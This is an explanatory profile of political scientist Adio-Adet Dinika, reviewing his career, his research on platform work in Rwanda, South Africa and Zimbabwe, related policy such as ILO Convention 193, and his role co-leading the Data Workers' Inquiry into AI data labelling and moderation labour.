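# Adio-Adet Dinika: career and research on platform work and the workers behind AI

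## Education, posts and the move to DAIR

Adio-Adet Dinika, who also publishes as Adio-Adet Tichafara Dinika, is a political scientist who studies platform work and the human labour behind artificial intelligence. He is a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and a postdoctoral researcher at ZeMKI, the Centre for Media, Communication and Information Research at the University of Bremen in Germany. He co-leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, his best-known project, which pays people who label data and moderate content to research their own workplaces. Before that, he wrote his doctoral thesis on app-based work in Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe.

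Platform work is paid work that people get through an app or website. It includes ride-hailing and delivery, where worker and customer are in the same city, and online freelancing and microtasks, which a worker can do for a client on another continent. Platform companies often rely on algorithmic management, in which software does much of a human manager's job, including assigning tasks, setting pay, and rating and suspending workers.

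Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling, moderating and checking the data that developers use to build AI systems. A data worker might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs to teach a model to recognise them. Content moderators review posts, images and videos to decide whether they break a platform's rules, which often means viewing violent or sexual material. Some data workers find their tasks on microtask websites, so data work overlaps with platform work, but others have jobs at outsourcing firms. Joan Kinyua, founding president of the Data Labelers Association of Kenya, told the AI Now Institute that large technology companies treat this labour as entry-level or temporary and assume this justifies poor treatment.

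Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she left the company. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes her departure as an "ouster". She wanted researchers to be able to set their own agenda outside the influence of the large technology companies. The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations funded the institute, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a nonprofit. Its members live in North America, Europe and Africa. DAIR holds that AI is not inevitable and that research should centre on the people a technology affects most. Its members say they want to find beneficial uses for AI where possible and to block it where it does more harm than good.

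### Zimbabwe and Bremen

Dinika holds a Master of Public Administration from the University of Zimbabwe; ZeMKI lists the degree without a year. The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research institute that hosted him, also credits him with a background in business management in an older profile, *Adio Dinika*. None of his institutional profiles names a first degree, so it is unclear whether that background comes from earlier study or from work. Mila (2025), an AI research institute in Montreal, calls him "a former platform worker" but does not name the platform or say when he worked on it.

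Dinika became a doctoral fellow at the Bremen International Graduate School of Social Sciences (BIGSSS) in February 2021, according to the curriculum vitae in *Adio-Adet Dinika*, published by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), a German research centre where he later held a fellowship. He was an affiliated fellow at BIGSSS, and in a 2022 contributor's note he said he was based at the Center for Labour and Politics at the University of Bremen. According to BIGSSS's *Adio-Adet Tichafara Dinika, Ph.D*, his dissertation is titled "Digital Labour Mirage: Dissecting Utopias in Africa's Gig Economy". It consists of three papers that question the optimism about digital work in Africa.

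Dinika finished his doctorate between November 2023 and August 2025, though BIGSSS does not give the date. CAIS lists him as a current doctoral fellow in a curriculum vitae whose latest entry begins in November 2023. Mila introduced him as Dr. Dinika, with a PhD in political science, on 25 August 2025.

### Early writing on digital policy

Dinika's first publications from Bremen dealt with who pays for Africa's internet and what they get in return. In June and July 2021 he took part in an online research programme on digital sovereignty, roughly the ability of a country and its citizens to control the digital systems and data they depend on. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin ran the programme with the University of Johannesburg. His contribution became a chapter, "Rethinking Digital Infrastructure Development in Africa", in Gehl Sampath and Tregenna's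 *Digital Sovereignty* (2022).

Dinika's chapter starts from a United Nations commission's estimate that Africa needs another $109 billion of investment to reach universal, affordable, fast internet access by 2030. At least 45% of Africans live 10 kilometres or more from a fibre network. Foreign companies supply much of the investment. Facebook was leading a consortium to lay a 37,000-kilometre undersea cable around the continent, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, and Google was building a cable from Portugal to South Africa. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks.

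Dinika compares this rush to the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa, with corporations in place of states. He argues that a company that pays for the connection can collect its users' data, and that if African governments have not agreed terms on where the data is stored and who may use it, the company decides. He borrows the economist Cecilia Rikap's term "intellectual monopoly" for a firm that systematically monopolises knowledge, uses it to grow and absorbs its competitors. In his view, African start-ups cannot reasonably compete with a company of Facebook's size.

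Dinika mainly recommends that African countries negotiate as a bloc through the African Union, since a single country such as Zimbabwe may face a company whose revenue is several times the country's GDP. He also recommends public-private partnerships that would manufacture equipment in Africa, employ African staff and store data on the continent. He expects local storage to create jobs and give governments more oversight of how companies use the data.

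The chapter is a short policy argument that Dinika built from press reports, consultancy figures and other scholars' work. He writes that Facebook's Free Basics, which offers free access to a limited set of websites, was present in at least 65 African countries, but a few pages later he counts only 54 countries in Africa. The scramble comparison also overstates the contrast between corporations and states, since he himself describes how the Chinese government drew Huawei and the equipment maker ZTE into its Digital Silk Road, a state programme of investment in digital infrastructure abroad. Neither problem undermines his point about bargaining power, which depends on the size of the companies and the terms of the contracts.

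He returned to the subject in *US China ICT investments*, an opinion article for Good Governance Africa that CAIS dates to 2022. Much of the evidence is the same, but the figure for Free Basics is now 28 countries, and Dinika says more about how the two powers differ. Chinese investment in information and communications technology (ICT) tends to run through African governments, with favourable loans for projects that Chinese companies then build. American companies deal less directly with governments and mostly keep their data centres in the United States, which leaves Africans without control of their data. China had lent Senegal $70 million for a national data centre with Huawei as supplier. The centre would keep data in the country, but Dinika asks whether Africans should worry about the data's security, given American accusations of espionage against Huawei, which the company denies.

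He sees both gains and losses for freedom of expression. Activists in Zimbabwe and Nigeria had used Twitter to hold political discussions and organise protests. But he also cites a count of at least 19 internet shutdowns in 14 African countries in 2021, and a report that Nigerian officials had discussed a national firewall with China's internet regulator. He concludes that more Chinese investment "can only imply more censorship". The evidence does not establish this, because the shutdown count does not show who built the networks, and a government can order a shutdown on equipment from any supplier. His warning is also hard to reconcile with the earlier chapter, where he had presented China's home-grown apps, which run under Chinese rules, as a good example of digital sovereignty.

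The article ends in favour of non-alignment between the two powers. Dinika calls optimism about technology's contribution to African development "justified", provided governments scrutinise the investments. He describes leapfrogging other regions into a new industrial revolution as "very attainable". At this stage he had more faith in digital development than the title of his dissertation suggests. Workers hardly appear in either piece, except as people who stand to gain jobs.

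### From digital policy to AI

Dinika joined DAIR as an intern in March 2023, while still a doctoral student, to work on a study of data workers' conditions. His first publication on AI was about its use in hiring. He presented it at the Weizenbaum Institute's annual conference in Berlin on 20 June 2023, and the proceedings came out that October (Weizenbaum Institute, *Out now*, 2023).

His co-author was Mona Sloane, a sociologist then at New York University's engineering school and its Center for Responsible AI. Sloane had already worked in this area, and Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists two papers from 2022, written with colleagues, that audited software for predicting job applicants' personalities.

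*AI and Inequality in Hiring and Recruiting* (Dinika and Sloane, 2023) is a peer-reviewed survey of existing research, which they call a field scan. Computer scientists, social scientists and management scholars had all studied AI in recruitment, but nobody had a full picture of how their findings on bias and labour-market inequality fitted together, particularly for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Dinika and Sloane used a semi-systematic literature review, a method that suits topics which several disciplines have approached in different ways. They found three overlapping themes (productivity, gender and AI bias) and made recommendations for future research. They did not test how any hiring tool treats applicants.

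This was probably Dinika's first published work on AI. The earlier publications that CAIS and ZeMKI list are about technology investment and digital skills, and the 2022 chapter is about broadband. Both lists omit that chapter, so they may also omit an earlier piece on AI. The hiring paper is about the risk that an AI system might judge job applicants unfairly, while the later research he became known for is about the workers who help to make such systems.

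In September 2023 he still discussed AI mainly as an issue of employment policy. In an African Business interview, *African governments should focus on urgent programmes to develop an AI-ready workforce* (2023), he said that AI would certainly lead to job losses, which weak social safety nets would make harder to bear in Africa than elsewhere. But he also thought the continent's young population gave it an advantage, if governments quickly trained people to work with AI.

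In September 2023 he began lecturing at Constructor University, a private university in Bremen, with a course on digital culture and consumerism. CAIS gives no end date for this job, and ZeMKI does not mention it in his current profile. In October he was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute. CAIS says he examined algorithmic management in African platform economies there, while the institute says he investigated the working conditions of data workers. He may well have done both, since he published an article on algorithmic control of African platform workers in the institute's journal in 2024 and also worked with the institute to support data workers.

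In November 2023 he moved from intern to researcher at DAIR. From April to September 2024 he was also a fellow at CAIS, with a project on the working conditions of data workers in sub-Saharan Africa.

Sources give different titles for his role at DAIR, mostly because they describe him at different dates. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile, which covers the period before November 2023, calls him a part-time intern. CAIS lists him as a researcher from November 2023. By 2024 some sources also called him a "research fellow", including Art Meets Radical Openness' *Adio Dinika*, a speaker profile for a festival that year, and Noema magazine's *Adio Dinika*, the page for an article he published in September 2024. "Research fellow" is the best title to use now because DAIR's own *Adio-Adet Dinika* uses it.

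ZeMKI (2026) still called him a "researcher" when it welcomed him as a new member on 20 May 2026. That notice repeats, almost word for word, the biography in Digital Constitutionalism's *Adio-Adet Dinika*, an undated profile on an academic network's website, so the wording is probably left over from an older text. The move from intern to researcher was a real change of post. No source dates a later promotion to research fellow, and "researcher" and "research fellow" may be names for the same job.

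### Mila and the return to Bremen

On 25 August 2025 Mila announced Dinika as one of 13 people in the first cohort of its AI Policy Fellowship. The fellowship lasted six months and paired researchers from other fields with Mila's AI specialists. His project was on giving workers a role in governing AI.

He had ties to ZeMKI by then or soon after. In February 2026, Digital Constitutionalism's *Algorithmic Accountability from Below* announced a roundtable he was hosting with ZeMKI as part of the Mila fellowship. The network's undated profile calls him an "advisory member" affiliated with ZeMKI's Lab on Platform Governance, Media, and Technology, which suggests a looser connection than employment.

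His postdoctoral post most likely began in April 2026. ZeMKI's announcements don't give the first day of his contract, but his project on African approaches to AI governance started on 1 April 2026 and will run until the end of March 2030, according to ZeMKI's *New transdisciplinary project on AI governance in Africa (AI PAN-AFRICANISM)* (2026). The Volkswagen Foundation funds the project, and ZeMKI names Dennis Redeker as its leader and Dinika as co-leader and one of two postdoctoral researchers on the initial team. Dinika had joined by 20 May, the date of the welcome notice, and has kept his fellowship at DAIR.

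## Doctoral research on platform work in three African countries

In his dissertation, Dinika set out to test techno-optimism, his name for the view that digital work will bring Africa jobs, flexibility and development. Klaus Schlichte, Jakob Fruchtmann and Martin Krzywdzinski supervised the thesis, which the University of Bremen published on 25 June 2024. For *Digital Labour Mirage* (2024), Dinika conducted more than 60 semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher has a list of topics but lets the conversation stray from it. He also used organisations' documents and his own field observations.

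He chose Rwanda, South Africa and Zimbabwe because they differ. In an outline of the thesis on the BIGSSS website, he describes Zimbabwe as a country in serious economic difficulty, South Africa as having a more developed digital economy, and Rwanda as an emerging digital hub. The outline seems early, because its list of papers doesn't match the finished thesis. The list begins with a general paper on whether digital work could relieve unemployment, inequality and poverty, and includes only one paper on conditions in platform work. The finished thesis omits the general paper and begins with one on digital skills training in Rwanda, followed by a paper on algorithmic management and a typology of platform workers.

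Dinika published a typology article, "Navigating labour's labyrinth", in the journal *Platforms & Society* in 2025, according to ZeMKI. In his thesis, he divides platform workers into five categories to show that insecurity and the ability to cope with it vary widely among people who all get their work through an app.

### Digital skills training in Rwanda

Dinika published two articles on Rwanda's training programmes, in 2022 and 2024, which differ in tone. The thesis abstract doesn't specify which became the first paper.

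For *Preparing African youths for the future of work* (2022), he read policy documents and interviewed 15 people with key roles in Rwanda. The country's economy had grown by an average of 7.2% a year in the decade to 2019, but it had not created enough jobs for the young people entering the labour market. In response, the government wanted to turn a farming country into a knowledge economy. Under one strategy, it aimed to move half the workforce out of farming and create 200,000 jobs a year, and it had a separate policy on digital skills. Kigali, the capital, had more than 20 hubs and incubators for digital start-ups. Dinika concluded that digitalisation could ease the region's employment problems through freelancing, outsourcing and start-ups. He thought Rwanda was doing well and that other African countries should evaluate its model.

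Policies and incubators are evidence of effort, but they don't show whether the people who took the courses found work. In the 2024 article, again based on interviews with stakeholders, Dinika saw significant potential in the training but found that the programmes lacked robust follow-up and that trainees needed more support after the courses ended. In the thesis abstract, he adds that such programmes risk worsening inequality.

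Dinika interviewed platform workers, including freelancers, between February and July 2021, and published his favourable account of Rwanda the following year. He had already recorded the workers' complaints by then, so he was not an optimist who changed his mind after talking to them. People who run or shape training programmes can describe what they offer, while freelancers can describe what the work is like afterwards.

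### Interviews with 41 platform workers

Dinika published his thesis research on algorithmic management as *Trapped in the Matrix* (2024) in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal. He interviewed 41 platform workers, 25 men and 16 women. Twenty were in Rwanda, 12 in Zimbabwe and 9 in South Africa. Fifteen were online freelancers, 12 were ride-hailing drivers, 8 were microtask workers and 6 were couriers. He found them through LinkedIn, Facebook, Twitter and referrals, and paid each the equivalent of an hour's work. The interviews he quotes took place between 6 February and 17 July 2021.

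He analysed the interviews using Philipp Mayring's method of qualitative content analysis, in which the researcher labels passages of text with codes and groups the codes into broader themes. Dinika took some codes from theory and others from what the workers told him, and he used a coding frame to apply them consistently. He focused the analysis on workers' loss of autonomy. The article is therefore useful for understanding the forms such losses take, but it does not reliably show how they compare with the benefits, because he did not code for both equally.

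Dinika drew on Marxist writers to ask who controls work and who profits from it. He combined their ideas with those of Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, who argued in 1965 that a country could be independent in name while foreigners controlled its economy. Dinika sees a similar dependence in platform work. Companies, often based in the West, take a share of African workers' earnings, set the terms alone, collect data on the workers and manage them with software developed elsewhere.

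The interviews provide direct evidence about the terms and the software, which workers deal with every day. They can't show how much money leaves the continent, so Dinika relies on other scholars for that part of the argument. Not all the owners are Western. The online magazine Bot Populi describes a driver in Mozambique who works for Yango, a ride-hailing app from a Russian conglomerate with headquarters in Dubai.

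### Income, tasks and conduct

Dinika reports that workers lost control over their income, tasks and conduct. A South African driver told him that the ride-hailing app Bolt took 30% of the driver's earnings and left no room to negotiate. Other workers complained that their income was unpredictable. A Zimbabwean microtask worker received plenty of tasks in some weeks and hardly any in others, however long they stayed online.

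A Rwandan delivery driver said the app chose both the orders and the routes, so the driver could not use their knowledge of local roads and traffic. Skilled freelancers had more choice over their tasks. A Zimbabwean app developer could hold out for well-paid jobs because clients needed the developer's skills. A Rwandan programmer could choose projects but then had to follow the platform's procedures rigidly.

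The clearest example of lost control over conduct comes from a Bolt driver in Zimbabwe, who said Bolt sent drivers to distant passengers without paying them for the journey to the pick-up. Drivers' ratings fell if they declined, and Bolt banned those whose rating dropped below 50%. When the driver complained, the driver was told that the system was automatic and nobody could do anything. Dinika defines this third loss as a loss of control over behaviour outside the task itself, but most of his examples, including this one, are about monitoring and ratings during the job. The boundary between tasks and conduct is therefore blurred, and the Bolt case could fit either category.

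All of this comes from the workers. Dinika didn't examine the platforms' software or check the commission rates and rating thresholds against company records. A driver can know that refusing rides led to a ban without knowing how the app calculated the rating, and part of the complaint is that workers can't find out. In another Zimbabwean account in the article, a driver had a passenger who was all smiles, then received a two-star rating with no explanation.

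### Subordinated agency and the "African autonomy paradox"

Dinika interprets these accounts through "subordinated agency", a concept that Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta developed in a 2021 study of remote gig workers. Platforms let freelancers reach clients around the world, choose among them, set their own hours and, to some extent, set their own prices. But they also change fees without consulting workers, expose them to global competition and give them few ways to object. Wood and Lehdonvirta call the resulting conflict a "structured antagonism". Dinika argues that this conflict is sharper in Africa, where workers who lose platform income often have no safety net and little legal protection.

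Workers pushed back in several ways. Dinika uses the term "algorithmic arbitrage" for switching between apps to earn more. A South African driver kept Bolt, Uber and inDrive on their phone, knew which app passengers preferred in each part of the city, and switched the others off at busy times. Freelancers in Zimbabwe tried to move clients off the platform and deal with them directly, but one developer said clients had sometimes refused to pay or disappeared before the final delivery.

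In Rwanda, motorcycle taxi drivers stopped work together to resist digital meters, which would stop them charging foreigners more. One driver said they had refused to carry anyone and that many people missed work as a result. The drivers had ties to each other that no platform had created, and Dinika sees the stoppage as traditional communal solidarity used against a new kind of control. He contrasts it with the sociologist Christine Gerber's finding that platforms can use online communities as a soft way of controlling workers.

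Those ties also make platform work harder, which is the core of what Dinika calls the "African autonomy paradox". Platforms promise flexibility, but their rules can conflict with duties to family and community. A transcriptionist in Kigali could have asked a human manager for a day off to attend a neighbour's funeral, but the platform offered no way to explain. Missing the funeral would turn the community against the worker, who might lose a good rating or the job if they missed the deadline instead.

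In Zimbabwe, workers spoke of *chimiro*, or social standing. A Harare driver said that being banned from an app was like being fired, and that neighbours wondered how anyone could fail at something so simple. Dinika calls this link between ratings and social status "uniquely African", but he has no interviews from outside Africa to compare, and a driver in a small European town might well feel the same shame. He does show that a day off can be a matter of belonging for a worker in Kigali, though Wood and Lehdonvirta's framework would count it under flexible hours.

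He also proposes adding physical safety to the concept, particularly for drivers. This seems sensible because the theory began with people working online from home. But none of the workers he quotes describes being in danger, so the article gives little support for the addition.

### Limits of the interview evidence

Dinika acknowledges that he would need larger samples to generalise across sectors and countries, and that interviews from one period can't show how the work changes. He chose people directly affected by platform management and recruited them through social media and referrals, so they may not be typical. With six couriers across three countries, he can't say much about couriers in any one of them. This sample doesn't support his description of falling control over income as a "pan-African trend". The interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and he doesn't discuss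 how it affected demand for rides or online work.

He notes that he did not systematically examine gender either. *Gendered inequalities of platform work in Africa*, a survey of workers on 18 platforms in five countries, found that men and women had similar experiences of many core features of platform work, including poor social protection and problems with contracts, management and representation. This gives some support to Dinika's claim that these problems are widespread, although he still can't say whether women face additional ones.

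The article gives more than one occupation for several participant numbers. Participant 25 is a ride-hailing driver in one passage and a freelance developer in another. Participant 27 appears as a microtask worker, a freelancer and a driver, and participant 41 as a driver studying to be an accountant and as a social media manager. Dinika doesn't say that these people held several jobs, though workers may well do so, and his sample counts place each person under a single type of work. He also attributes almost identical sentences about ignoring a platform's rules to participants 25 and 31.

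Some of these may be editing errors. The article also contains an unrelated paragraph about choosing examples to train machine-learning models. These problems make it harder to tell how many people support each finding, but they don't show that any particular account is wrong.

One interviewee worked night shifts for Zimworx, which Dinika describes as a labour outsourcing company, so the job was not platform work in the usual sense. The worker complained that night shifts were beneath a graduate, an objection to the job's status that had little to do with algorithms.

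### Platform work compared with informal work

Cieslik, Banya and Vira (2022) argue in *Offline contexts of online jobs* that it is fairer to compare platform work with informal work, which people do without registration or legal protection, than with secure employment. They report that the informal economy supports up to 90% of working people in sub-Saharan Africa. Critics of platform work often compare it with jobs that come with a contract, sick pay and a minimum wage, but few Africans have such jobs. For someone whose alternative is driving an ordinary taxi, a 30% commission may be worth paying if the app finds enough passengers.

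Cieslik and colleagues surveyed 138 ride-hailing drivers in Lagos, Nigeria, and found some gains over ordinary taxi work. Apps raised earnings by making it easier to find customers, and some platforms gave access to insurance and credit. But drivers worked longer hours and still had no labour standards or social protection, and an oversupply of drivers tended to push fares down. The balance between these gains and drawbacks depended on the platform.

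The credit may benefit drivers less than it appears to. Moove, which finances cars for Uber drivers, automatically deducts weekly repayments from their earnings. Bot Populi reports that when costs rose in Nigeria, Moove doubled repayments without giving drivers longer to pay. Drivers who fear losing the car will accept worse conditions to keep it. In *The plat formalisation fallacy*, Mallett (2025) uses the case of motorcycle taxis in Uganda to dispute the broader claim that platforms make informal work more formal.

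Dinika's research can't show whether platform workers are better off, because it has no comparison group and no systematic data on earnings or hours. Researchers would need to follow many platform workers and similar people in other jobs over time, and compare the two groups. Lay and Tafese, who studied platform work in Africa with quantitative methods, note that little is known about how online work compares with other jobs in local labour markets, partly because large samples and data of this kind are scarce.

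His interviews help explain what workers give up. The Rwandan motorcycle drivers are the best example because they were comparing the meter with informal work. They already had a way to set fares, and they stopped work to keep it. The Johannesburg driver who was studying accountancy gives some support to the view that workers gain from platforms, since driving brought in money and left time for a degree. An app may bring a driver more passengers but also take away the power to bargain with them, and whether that is worth it depends on what else the driver could do.

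Workers' views can also change. The Digital Taxi Association of Kenya did not object at first when the government classed drivers as self-employed, because the drivers saw themselves that way. As the lack of employment protections became clearer, most of those asked said they would support reclassification, according to Bot Populi.

### Policy proposals and the ILO convention

Dinika calls for collective bargaining rights and for workers to help design, run and oversee the software that manages them. He wants governments to set minimum wage standards, extend social protection to platform workers and clarify who counts as an employee. Platforms would have to disclose how they set pay, assign tasks, evaluate workers and use their data. He also recommends training for less skilled workers, more support for organisations that represent them, and common rules across the continent through bodies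 such as the African Union.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty that addresses many of the same issues. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes the convention as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. It applies to workers in the formal and informal economy, whether they work online or in person.

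Dinika's proposal for collective bargaining has the clearest counterpart in the Convention, which protects that right for employees and the self-employed alike. The Convention only partly matches his proposal on wages. OnLabor's *Making Gig Work Pay* explains that Article 10(2) guarantees the minimum wage, excluding tips, only to platform workers in an employment relationship, so a great deal depends on who counts as an employee. Governments must take steps to classify workers correctly, mainly according to how they actually work and how platforms pay them, regardless of what the contract calls them. But the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the Convention leaves significant room for national interpretation on classification and doesn't settle the debates over pay and social protection.

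The Convention also covers algorithmic management. Under Article 16, workers can request human review of certain automated decisions, including those that stop them from being paid. eTrade for all lists rules on suspension and deactivation among the Convention's protections, and these rules address the kind of complaint the Zimbabwean Bolt driver made. Dinika's proposal goes further by having workers help design the systems that make such decisions.

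The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and its effect will depend on how they implement it. Some African governments had begun to regulate platforms before the vote. Kenya capped ride-hailing commissions at 18% in 2022, compared with the 30% that the South African driver described. South Africa has proposed widening the legal definition of an employee, which could give platform workers a minimum wage and paid leave. According to Bot Populi, many South African platform workers would prefer to remain self-employed, and the proposal does little to protect them. This is a difficulty for Dinika too, because he wants workers to have more say but also wants to bring platform work into the formal economy.

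The Convention covers data labelling and content moderation done through platforms, the kind of work Dinika had begun to study by the time he published his thesis. It is less clear how much the Convention will help data workers employed by outsourcing firms.

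## The Data Workers' Inquiry and Dinika's part in it

Dinika was a doctoral student when Milagros Miceli approached him in mid-2023 about the idea that became the Data Workers' Inquiry (DWI). Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, leads research at DAIR and heads a research unit at the Weizenbaum Institute. She had studied data workers since 2018, including young people in Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria. Miceli recalls in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025) that she had built a career on these workers' stories while their working conditions stayed the same. She wanted data workers to be paid to do the research themselves.

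She turned to Dinika because he had researched platform labour in sub-Saharan Africa extensively. She calls him "instrumental" in making sense of her early ideas and turning them into a draft proposal. Camilla Salim Wagner and Laurenz Sachenbacher then joined to run the project day to day. Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organiser from the United States, helped the team meet academic expectations while keeping to its original purpose. Several funders lost interest when they realised workers would be free to name the companies they worked for and organise against them. Gebru was the first to offer help, and the money came from DAIR and Germany's research ministry.

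Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team* lists Dinika as a member of the organising team under Miceli, the principal investigator, and credits him with expertise in political economy and labour activism. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* names Miceli, Dinika and the three other organisers as leaders of the team, which is the basis for calling him a co-lead. He is also one of the five editors of the workers' pieces.

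### Workers' inquiry and WIRM

In 1880 Karl Marx published a list of 100 questions for French workers on topics such as wages, contracts and the cost of living. He argued that only workers could describe their conditions with full knowledge, and hoped that answering would prepare them to act together. Later groups revived the idea, including the Kolinko collective, which investigated call centres in 1999. The DWI team takes from Marx the claim that workers have epistemic authority, meaning that others should treat them as the people who know their work best. The team combines this with participatory action research, in which researchers and the people affected by a problem study it together in order to change it.

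In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), Miceli, Dinika and five co-authors call their procedure Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology (WIRM). The paper doesn't state what each author contributed. The procedure has four steps, which the authors say overlap in practice.

The team first recruits data workers, mostly through contacts built up over years. Recruits must work on platforms or for outsourcing firms and already be involved in organising. The team also looks for a mix of countries and workplaces. It calls the recruits "community researchers". Each was offered 50 to 70 hours of work over two to three months at €35 an hour (€1,750 to €2,450 in total). This is about what an entry-level researcher at a German academic institution earns per hour, and the team could not afford more. On the day of the launch, Miceli told Dachwitz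 that some data workers in Kenya earned as little as $2 an hour (*The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*, 2024).

Next, the community researchers attend group sessions on research methods and data management. Each has an adviser from the organising team, usually someone who shares a language with them or already has their trust. They choose their own research question and then interview or survey their co-workers. Each also manages a budget to cover travel, pay participants and hire people such as illustrators.

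Some workers use Marx's questions as a starting point. Three content moderators at Telus Digital, an outsourcing company that works for Meta in Germany, rewrote his questionnaire to suit their jobs. They added questions about work-life balance and about making moderation a recognised profession, then used the questionnaire to interview colleagues for a podcast. *Our Methodology*, from the Data Workers' Inquiry, describes a larger role for the organisers in this step, listing adapting and condensing Marx's questions among the kinds of guidance they provide.

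In the third step, the community researchers analyse their findings and decide how to present them. They have made comics, films, podcasts, written reports and zines, which are small self-published magazines. The organisers help with structure and editing, find translators and pay for production. The workers are the authors and own the results, which the project publishes under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

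The final step is to publish the work and use it for organising. Many data workers have signed non-disclosure agreements, and migrants may lose their visas if they lose their jobs. At the launch, Dinika called the research "dangerous work" because some participants still worked for the companies they were describing (Rand and Hendrix, 2024, *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices*). Community researchers decide whether to use their own names and name their employers. Local lawyers review every piece before publication. The moderators at Telus named both Telus and Meta but used pseudonyms and distorted their voices. They also recorded in German because their accents in English might have given them away.

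### Richard Mathenge's documentary

Dinika's contribution is easiest to trace in a film by Richard Mathenge about the African Content Moderators Union. Mathenge spent two years as a data annotator and team leader at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi whose clients included Meta and OpenAI. For OpenAI, he helped train ChatGPT to deal with toxic text. He and his colleagues formed the union in 2023, so he already had the organising experience the project required.

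In *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), Mathenge set out to explain why Sama's workers had unionised and to encourage data workers elsewhere to do the same. He chose film because people find it hard to believe that companies that call themselves ethical can exploit their workers, and he wanted viewers to hear from the workers themselves. He had long discussions with all five organisers about how to tell the story. Dinika then travelled to Nairobi and helped with the interviews.

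The film features three former Sama workers: Mophat Okinyi, who chaired the union, and two colleagues whom Mathenge calls Kings and Maureen. Okinyi describes labelling violent text and says managers turned down requests for counselling because the daily targets left no time for it. Mathenge ends the film by demanding living wages, transparent pay, fair recruitment, training that leads to better jobs, and a role for unions. He published the film under his own name and identified Sama.

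Mathenge and Okinyi spoke at the project's online launch. Dinika asked Okinyi and Kauffman whether data workers know what they are helping to build. Okinyi said he had not known who the client was on almost any of his projects, which made it impossible to hold the client responsible for violating workers' rights. Kauffman said that on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a microtask website, she had once stopped a task that involved finding footpaths across a border in aerial photographs. She could not tell whether the client wanted to help the people crossing or detain them.

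Dinika took a larger part in this inquiry than organisers normally do under WIRM, where community researchers usually interview their co-workers themselves. He had already interviewed platform workers for his doctorate, but he said at the launch that his understanding of exploitation before the Nairobi trip was "a drop in the ocean".

### The number of workers and countries

The project counted 15 data workers from Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon and Germany in the press release for its launch on 8 July 2024, *The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and Weizenbaum Institute launch the Data Worker's Inquiry*. The Weizenbaum Institute also gives 15 but leaves Lebanon out of the list of countries. This may be because one of the workers, Roukaya al-Hammada, is a Syrian refugee living in Lebanon.

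The 2025 paper gives the most complete later count, with 25 workers and 21 works between 2023 and 2025. It lists ten countries, adding Colombia, Brazil, France, Spain and Nigeria to the five in the press release. The introduction on the Data Workers' Inquiry homepage gives nine countries on five continents, while a later passage gives 19 workers in six countries. The second count is probably left over from an earlier stage of the project. The five continents are harder to explain, because all ten countries in the paper are in Africa, Asia, Europe or South America.

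Late in 2026 the project published a report by Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her housework as training data for robots. If the project counts her as a community researcher, she brings the total to at least 26 workers in 11 countries.

### Dinika's CAIS project

During his 2024 fellowship at CAIS, Dinika used workers' inquiry in his own project on data workers in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Uncovering the Invisible Workforce*, he planned to collect accounts from workers and compare them with laws, policies and the structure of the industry. He would look for recurring themes in this material and use critical discourse analysis, which examines how language reflects and supports power.

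In the interviews he found low wages, insecure jobs and a lack of legal protection, and he attributed many of these problems to the absence of enforceable labour standards. His published summary doesn't give the number of interviews, the countries or any pay figures. The project overlapped with DWI in time and subject, so it is unclear whether these interviews were separate from those he helped with for DWI.

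He also supported the workers' efforts to form unions. Working with the Weizenbaum Institute, he put data workers in touch with journalists, helped them plan their advocacy and introduced them to potential allies in richer countries. He says he has continued this support since the fellowship. He doesn't name the unions or say what the workers achieved with his help.

### What insiders can find out

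Miceli had interviewed around 100 data workers before DWI, but she told Dachwitz she would never know how it felt to depend on the work. She said that community researchers know what to ask and that their colleagues trust them because they have been through the same things.

Botlhokwa Ranta's inquiry gives the clearest evidence for this. Ranta, a South African who had moderated content for Meta at Sama, interviewed other migrant women who worked there. She said they trusted her with their stories because of the "sisterhood" between them. She also learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. She and the DWI team raised money that allowed 11 women to get new passports and travel home. An outside researcher could have heard about these women only from someone who knew where they were and whom they would talk to.

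Insiders can also see problems in the data itself. Okinyi, who checked the quality of other workers' labels, noticed that frustrated colleagues were labelling inaccurately. He later linked this to "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make. His job let him observe the bad labels, but not how much they affected the finished model. The case for workers' epistemic authority is much stronger for what happens at work than for causes they cannot observe.

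### Selection, verification and campaigning

The Data Workers' Inquiry recruits only people who are already organising, so its findings can't show how common their experiences are among data workers. Workers who join a union or an association probably have more complaints than those who don't. At least six of the community researchers had worked at Sama. Their separate accounts make the complaints about that company more convincing, but add less to what is known about the rest of the industry.

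Miceli and colleagues defend choosing experienced organisers on grounds of safety, since organisers have the knowledge and contacts to deal with the risks of speaking out. This is a good reason when participants could lose their jobs, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. The researchers present their paper as an account of a method and leave the findings to the workers' own pieces.

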